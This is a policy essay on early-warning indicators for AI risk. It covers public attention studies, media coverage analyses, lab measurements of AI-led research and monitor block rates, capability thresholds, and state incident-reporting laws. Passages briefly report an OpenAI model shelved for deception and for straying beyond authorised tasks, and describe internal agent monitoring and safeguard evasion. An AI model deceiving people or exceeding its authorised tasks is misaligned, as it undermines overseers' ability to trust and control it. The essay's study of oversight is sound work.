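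Most people give AI little thought as a political issue. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to interest the public in AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide it. A citizens' forum can pay attention to even fewer issues, since a weekend is long enough for one or two questions and every extra weekend costs money.

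AI also raises too many questions at once. *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), a workshop report from the Shaping AI project at the University of Warwick, describes how policy debate about AI grew rapidly from around 2016, with separate alarms about misinformation, exploitation, racism, privacy and physical harm. Experts' warnings about genetically modified food had directly shaped the problems that policymakers took up. But governments in Britain, France, Germany and Canada preferred flexible arrangements for AI, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and it remained unclear how a concern became a priority. The Warwick researchers are critical of the technology industry's influence, but they too thought debate needed to settle on some definitions of the problem.

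A specific indicator can help focus public debate. A forum on whether AI threatens democracy could talk for a month without agreeing on what the question meant, but one on whether campaigns may use bots that most voters mistake for people could look at test results, hear from campaigners and recommend a rule.

### How a list of signs can close a debate

According to Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, appraisal of a technology "closes down" debate when it gives decision-makers a single recommended course, and "opens up" debate when it shows how the answer depends on people's assumptions and values and on the options they consider. In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008), he argues that citizens' panels are as prone to closing down debate as expert analysis, because whoever frames the question can use either one to justify a decision already made. On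 this view, adding citizens to a panel on early-warning indicators does not prevent the problem if the organisers have already fixed the question.

A canary list closes down debate when someone chooses the target event, before any expert maps the milestones leading to it. A map of the milestones towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) leaves out the question of who owns the data centres. Someone who thinks that question is the important one can't raise it by disputing a link between milestones, because she objects to the subject of the map. In *Which Way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) warn that when narrow academic, commercial or governmental interests steer research, they tend to sideline the views of less privileged people. They add that some of the biggest changes of direction in technology came from social movements instead of orderly policy debate, and they find it hard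 to imagine nineteenth-century cities getting sewers without such pressure.

Cremer herself made a related case with Kemp in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They argued that existing methods of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they said dominated the field. This approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, and takes its idea of value from utilitarianism, transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters enormously). They wrote that most people don't hold these values, and that the approach suits elites who are themselves adding to the risk.

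The definition of catastrophe affects which signs a panel would watch for. If catastrophe means extinction, a panel might watch for AI that helps people make pathogens, and might see a long ban on AI research as a sign of lower risk. If it means the loss of a vast technological future, a world that survives in comfort but gives up advanced technology could also count as a catastrophe, and an equally careful panel might treat the same ban as a warning sign.

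Cremer's two papers are compatible, since the canaries paper invited citizens to help choose the target event. But the criticism applies to any panel that takes its target event from a small field without discussion. A panel can accept this criticism and still watch for risks that most people don't yet fear. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the public did, and a majority vote then would have left it off the list.

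Research on public statistics gives broader reasons to think that indicators can narrow debate. In *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied how international bodies measure violence against women, human trafficking and human rights. She found that people with expertise and money have most say over what gets measured, and that new indicators tend to reuse existing data, which makes harms that nobody has counted harder to see. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when others distrust their judgement, because numbers seem impersonal. People can therefore stop arguing once officials cite a number, even if it doesn't resolve their disagreement.

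The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was school testing, where scores stop being a good guide to learning once teachers teach to the test.

Both problems could affect AI canaries. METR's graph tracks software tasks that a computer can check, and no equally famous graph tracks how chatbots affect friendships. A company that faces new duties above a certain score has a reason to stay just below it. However, Merry, Porter and Campbell were writing about figures that governments used for years to rank countries, justify budgets and judge schools. People have less time and less reason to distort an indicator that prompts a single debate.

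### What individuals worry about

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on public discussion of extreme risks, treats the editorial as one of several complaints that extinction was getting too much attention. The complaint that one risk distracts from another can refer to what individuals worry about, what the media cover, what lawmakers work on, or whose views are heard. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a newspaper could fill with stories about extinction while its readers went on worrying about their jobs.

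The best evidence is about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, in samples balanced for gender and ideology. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

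Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

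The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for multiple tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
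| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
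| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made participants more inclined to think that AI could cause it. If anything, it also made them more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. Throughout, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

One result favours the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that only just missed significance after adjustment. The third and largest study found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely to be the general pattern. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Participants in the second study included Britons, and each rated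 a single statement of each kind, while those in the third were Americans who rated all the statements. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

The article's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its results, which show no consistent distraction. Hoes said more carefully in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

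The ratings also can't fully measure the shift in attention that critics fear, because a participant can give every harm a ten but has limited time to spend on them. Someone could rate bias in hiring as highly as before and still spend the evening reading about extinction. The experiments also measured a response to five headlines, while critics were worried about years of coverage. None of the headlines was about an early-warning indicator in the strict sense, and a concrete sign might hold people's attention longer than a general warning.

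### What moves people to act

Forcing people to choose between messages comes closer to measuring scarce attention. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. They wanted to find out which messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. Each question showed four of the messages, and participants picked the most and the least compelling. Each participant answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times.

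Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality and mental health did poorly, although one badly received message about an AI therapist accounted for much of the mental health result. Existential risk came last, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

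These scores are relative, so they don't show that messages about extinction, which came last, put people off, or that messages about jobs, which came first, work. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Nobody in the test had to sign or write anything. The survey also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the public argument about extinction that followed it.

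Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to mobilise the public for measures against AI risk, including extinction, which they regard as a serious danger. They recommended talking about jobs and children because this would create "policy demand" for broader safeguards. Their aims don't invalidate the ranking, which went against the message that first moved many people in their own field. But their advice could narrow debate in the opposite direction from the one *Nature* complained of. If campaigners who fear extinction talk in public mainly about children and jobs, voters will hear less about the danger the campaigners think is greatest, and may support rules that do little about it.

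There is fairly good evidence that news about extinction risk doesn't make individuals stop caring about immediate harms. There is much less evidence about how they divide their time and political effort, though concrete harms seem to attract more of both.

### What the media cover

Little of the reporting on AI's harms in the two years after ChatGPT's release was about human extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned at least one negative effect of AI.

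| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The analysis missed many articles because of paywalls. A language model sorted the rest, and people who checked a sample found that about 15 per cent of its labels were plainly wrong. Errors on this scale could change the order of the smaller categories, but they could hardly turn 7 per cent into a majority. The news in those years may have neglected the environmental impact of AI, which right-leaning outlets mentioned in only 0.7 per cent of their articles.

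Broad categories can hide what readers are learning about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's second study, sorted coverage in six countries with a different scheme. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote about discrimination and toxic content in 36 per cent of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 25 per cent for left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often complained about bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones often complained about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Under the heading of AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones wrote about loss of control and extinction. An official who counted only the categories would greatly overestimate how much the two groups agreed.

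*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, also found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures, and a cautious tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, using language models to extract each story's lesson. North American stories about AI had cautionary lessons far more often than those elsewhere. However, North American news was more negative in general. The study's statistical model gave a 33 per cent chance that a North American article about AI would be negative, but 41 per cent for an article about something else. Adjusting for tone reduced the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5.

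That adjustment may go too far. A warning about AI usually makes a story's tone negative, so removing the effect of tone also removes some real concern about AI. Even so, the comparison with other news is a useful check on anyone who takes gloomy headlines as a sign that an indicator has worked, because American newspapers would have printed many gloomy headlines without it, whether about AI or something else.

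None of this measures displacement, which would require showing that stories about one harm became scarcer because stories about another increased. A harm's share of coverage can fall even as the number of stories about it rises. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI's harms in one year, 70 of them about extinction, and 2,000 the next year, 400 of them about extinction. The share about other harms falls from 93 to 80 per cent, although the number of such articles rises from 930 to 1,600. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that the shares of some have risen while others have fallen. This shows which themes are gaining on the rest, but a theme with a falling share may still be getting more coverage. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI incidents have been getting more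 media attention while falling as a share of all news about AI.

Media coverage up to late 2024 therefore gives the distraction argument little support. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues end before METR published its graph and nearly two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't show how a famous indicator or a warning shot affects the rest of the news.

### What lawmakers work on

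Lawmakers can take up fewer issues than newspapers can, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, the distraction argument holds only if talk of existential risk leads politicians to concentrate on future AI and this concentration takes something away from work on present harms. The analysis finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not declined and in some cases had grown alongside talk of extinction.

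The growth of work on present harms does not quite settle the matter, since that work might have grown faster without the competition. The main events of 2023 are also mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Two days after he signed it, Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control of the most advanced systems. The British government explained that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Dividing the work this way may have been sensible, but presidents and prime ministers give some bodies much more attention than others.

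More recently, Senator Josh Hawley has taken up both kinds of risk. He introduced the bill to make companies report job losses caused by AI in November 2025, and chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026. He is only one senator, but his record is some evidence that concern about one risk hasn't driven out concern about the other.

Narrowing may be easier to find in the wording of laws than in the number of hearings. TIME reports that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. Official records will therefore contain few of the smaller harms that people face every day. If lawmakers later use those records to decide what matters, they will repeat the pattern that Merry described. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a similar argument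 by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It contrasts this argument with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

The claim that indicators distract lawmakers from other risks is unproven, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the evidence against the same claim about individuals. Researchers could test it by counting hearings, bills, staff and money by type of risk before and after an indicator became well known, and comparing the changes with those in a legislature that paid the indicator little attention.

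### Who gets a hearing

Narrowness in the debate is easy to document only in the range of people who take part, and it predates the recent warnings. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that nearly 60 per cent of British news articles about AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Tech Policy Press's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage worked in commercial technology. Of the people mentioned, 61 per cent worked in commercial technology and only 3.5 per cent came from civil society organisations. The British study counted each source once, so its one-third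 figure and the 67 per cent for the *New York Times* don't show that industry's share doubled.

The Warwick project studied the years just before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In 2021 its researchers asked British specialists to name the most important AI controversies of the previous decade. Facial recognition came up most often, along with biased data and corporate research culture. The researchers then analysed Twitter conversations about five disputes. In March 2023, about 35 experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts met in London to judge the results.

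They found a debate that was "diverse but relatively narrow". Researchers, activists and people from industry all took part, but nearly everyone had direct knowledge of AI. Policymakers and professionals such as doctors and lawyers were prominent in only one dispute, over the sharing of NHS patients' data with DeepMind. By the time Shaping AI published its report that April, Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development, and the report complained that industry figures like these now dominated a public discussion that had once included more kinds of expert. The report reflected the judgement of specialists in AI and society, some of whom had lost public attention, and Twitter is a poor sample of any public. But workshop participants also criticised their own side. They thought that experts had dominated the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict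 reoffending, and that the debate showed a white, middle-class bias.

Adding critics to a story doesn't necessarily widen the range of opinions. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023, which found more tension and doubt than hype. Yet the papers generally presented AI as inevitable and treated only its direction as undecided. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, thought journalists should arguably have given more space to people who had long called for radical resistance to the way AI is being developed and rolled out. An indicator could reinforce the impression of inevitability, because a countdown to an event suggests that the event will happen.

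The industry was already dominant in 2018, so indicators didn't create its dominance, but they could make it worse. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced systems, and reporters will call the people who have the numbers. The three competing explanations of the Hugging Face break-in came from safety researchers, law professors and critics of AI reporting, a wider range than Musk and his co-signatories. But all of them were specialists, unlike most of the people who told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. People who design indicators have more reason to worry about this kind of narrowing than about the other three.

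### Designing indicators that leave room

The simplest precaution is to choose more than one target event and to let different groups choose them. A set might cover serious cyberattacks by AI agents, a collapse in entry-level hiring, and wrongful refusals of benefits by automated systems. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that people can take on a new worry about AI without dropping an old one, so a second or third event probably wouldn't weaken concern about the first. With three signs per event, three events make nine things to follow, but ten would make thirty and bring back the confusion that indicators were supposed to reduce.

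Publishers can also print the dissent. A causal map should show how the experts split on each arrow, and the minority should be able to name the sign they would watch instead. This would open up the appraisal in Stirling's sense, because officials would see which disagreement their decision depends on. Naming dissenting experts in the announcement would also help reporters on a deadline. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, argued that public engagement makes choices about technology more rigorous as well as more democratic. Publishing dissent has both benefits too, since errors are easier to find when the objections are public.

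To counter the problem Merry described, each set of indicators could come with a list of harms that nobody is measuring and an estimate of what it would cost to start measuring them. Campbell's law is a reason to also use several measures of the same thing and change the test questions regularly. A fixed date for reconsidering the target events would give people who lost the first argument another chance to make their case.

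No one has tested whether these measures reduce narrowing, but an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could be adapted to do it. Researchers could show one group a single indicator, another group three indicators for different target events, and a third group the single indicator with a dissenting expert's comment. Everyone would then divide 100 points among six risks according to how much time they thought a citizens' forum should spend on each. With a fixed total, participants couldn't rate every risk highly, as they could on separate scales from one to ten. Asking them again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

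## Who holds the measurements and what a warning obliges anyone to do

The public can respond only to indicators it can see, and AI companies hold many of the most informative ones. They know what their unreleased models can do, how much of their research AI already performs, and how often AI agents misbehave on company computers. Outsiders find out when a company decides to publish, gives an evaluator access, or has to report to the authorities.

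Public tests are a poor substitute for companies' internal measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, because the companies hold that evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". What a company holds back can change the conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that people who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the results for its internal models ruled that out.

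### Anthropic's 26 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic published estimates of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The best-known estimate is that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a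 general instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this measurement, because the records are private. A model also rated work by its own model family, and any rating errors could push the figure up or down. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the steep rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26 per cent figure.

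The figures on oversight are harder to interpret because they measure how much the monitors block or flag, but not how much they miss. In August, Anthropic's live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made, or over 20,000 actions. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as the company's own risk teams have. METR has come closest to filling this role so far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because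 of evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redaction leaves the public with a conclusion and only part of the argument for it. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with marked exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing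 important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely continuations.

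In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure, and acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the data, which cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

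Outsiders can refit the lines through OpenAI's data points but cannot check the points themselves. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports researcher Toby Ord's worry that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. A bigger problem for anyone using loss as an early-warning indicator is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, so an official who watched only loss would have missed it.

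Anthropic answered with its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Another is that the two companies' curves are hard to compare, since models that divide text into pieces differently get different scores. The next day, METR staff addressed why OpenAI's loss data break from their trend while two broader indexes of ability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output.

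### How a capability threshold works

Pachocki also wanted companies to agree on "common limits". In Kaplan's description, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires a stated action.

To set one, a company decides what level of ability would be dangerous without better safeguards, and designs a test for it. It can't wait for a model to reach that level, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. It therefore sets an alert level lower down. If ability doubles at a steady rate,

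alert level = danger level ÷ 2^((time between tests + time to respond) / doubling time)

Suppose a company decides that a time horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous. It tests every 3.6 months and needs another 3.6 months to install safeguards. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the alert level should be 40 hours. If the company had assumed the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, it would have chosen 78 hours. The table shows the worst case, in which a model scores just below the alert level at one test.

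| | Alert at 40 hours | Alert at 78 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test that just misses the alert level | 39 hours | 77 hours |
| Next test, which triggers the alert | 78 hours | 154 hours |
| Safeguards ready | 156 hours | 308 hours |

With the outdated estimate, the safeguards arrive when the model is at nearly twice the dangerous level. The margin must also cover errors in the test. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test could not have shown whether the model was above or below a 40-hour alert level.

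Developers' frameworks contain most of these parts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning, with early-warning tests that left a buffer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". For AI that improves AI, a model is at "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of "Critical" is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months running. This sign would appear only after the acceleration had happened, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. OpenAI promises safeguards before release at "High", and during development as well at "Critical".

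The promised action is the easiest part to weaken. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic's 2023 policy included commitments to pause, and that a February 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. A roadmap can be useful, but a company that misses a date on it doesn't have to pause.

### Who decides that a line has been crossed

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Over nine months, the company and its evaluators came much closer to agreeing that this kind of acceleration was happening.

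| 2026 | Assessment |
| --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophe from automated research at very low |
| August | Anthropic finds its research significantly faster because of AI, but doesn't yet believe it is twice as fast |
| September | Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| November | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |

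The August assessment comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and the September one comes from Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's report and the company's policy.

METR's estimates of the acceleration are open to dispute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Progress would then have crossed a "twice as fast" threshold that counts every cause, but fallen just short of one that counts only AI's contribution.

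Both readings are defensible, and the company that wrote the threshold also decides what it means and will bear the consequences of crossing it. Outside evaluators can embarrass a company that chooses a convenient reading, but they can't overrule it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence, which would at least let someone else read METR's report without the gaps.

### What companies did

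Internal warnings have sometimes changed what companies do. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. A test result stopped a release, which is close to how a threshold should work. But a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Cancelling a release also doesn't by itself stop a company's own staff from using the model.

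By contrast, no particular result triggered Anthropic's decision at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

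The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. The estimate comes from a model of a process nobody has observed, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not promised to wait. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic uses it to improve its security, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

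Governments had a chance to make such choices mandatory in September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

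### What the state laws require

American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal what a company has left out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

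Officials will see more than the public. Under SB 53, anyone can read a developer's framework, but incident reports and summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts both from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly account that combines the incident reports and removes names. With so few large developers, this account may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous. Companies may report more candidly in private, and some details would help attackers, but confidentiality also prevents the public from debating warnings that only the office has received.

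A deadline also starts only once a company decides that an event counts. SB 53's definition of a critical incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and model deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify is arguable, since it injured nobody. The earlier alerts inside OpenAI would have made better warnings, but they probably would not qualify. Few countries handle near misses any better. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

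SB 53 requires a company to describe its own thresholds and can penalise it for breaking its own framework, but it doesn't set a level of ability at which the company must stop. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Illinois audits could expose a company that ignores its framework, but if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own rules, they won't flag rules that are weak.

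### A proposal modelled on bank regulation

Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, is meant to tie the response to the measurement. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and allowed the requirement to rise during credit booms. Mehta wants similar rules for the AI systems that companies use internally. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and legislators could make the scheme compulsory later.

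In the layer that handles reports, company test teams, contractors, independent researchers and government evaluators would send findings in a standard form to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each finding to the group that responds to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed beforehand on what to do, such as cutting a system off from the network. The coordinator could also notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating safeguards at two companies.

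The other layer scores each system on three metrics and tightens the controls on it when the scores are bad. Mehta works through the example of an invented research agent, Model X.

| Metric | Calculation | Model X | Illustrative limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training computation × autonomy × reach | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Hours of testing × testers' independence × their access | 588 | At least 1,000 |
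| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Multiplying that by the best estimates of its autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which would keep it out of the strictest tier. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the regulator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This is a clever part of the proposal, because a company that hides information faces stricter rules. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those were by the company's own staff, whose hours count for only 0.3 each. Model X fails on all three metrics. It loses write access to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the company can't give it new users or tools.

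Requirements would also rise across the industry when a public index showed capabilities surging. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide how much to tighten the requirements. Some discretion is sensible, because the index can't show whether a surge reflects a dangerous race or ordinary progress.

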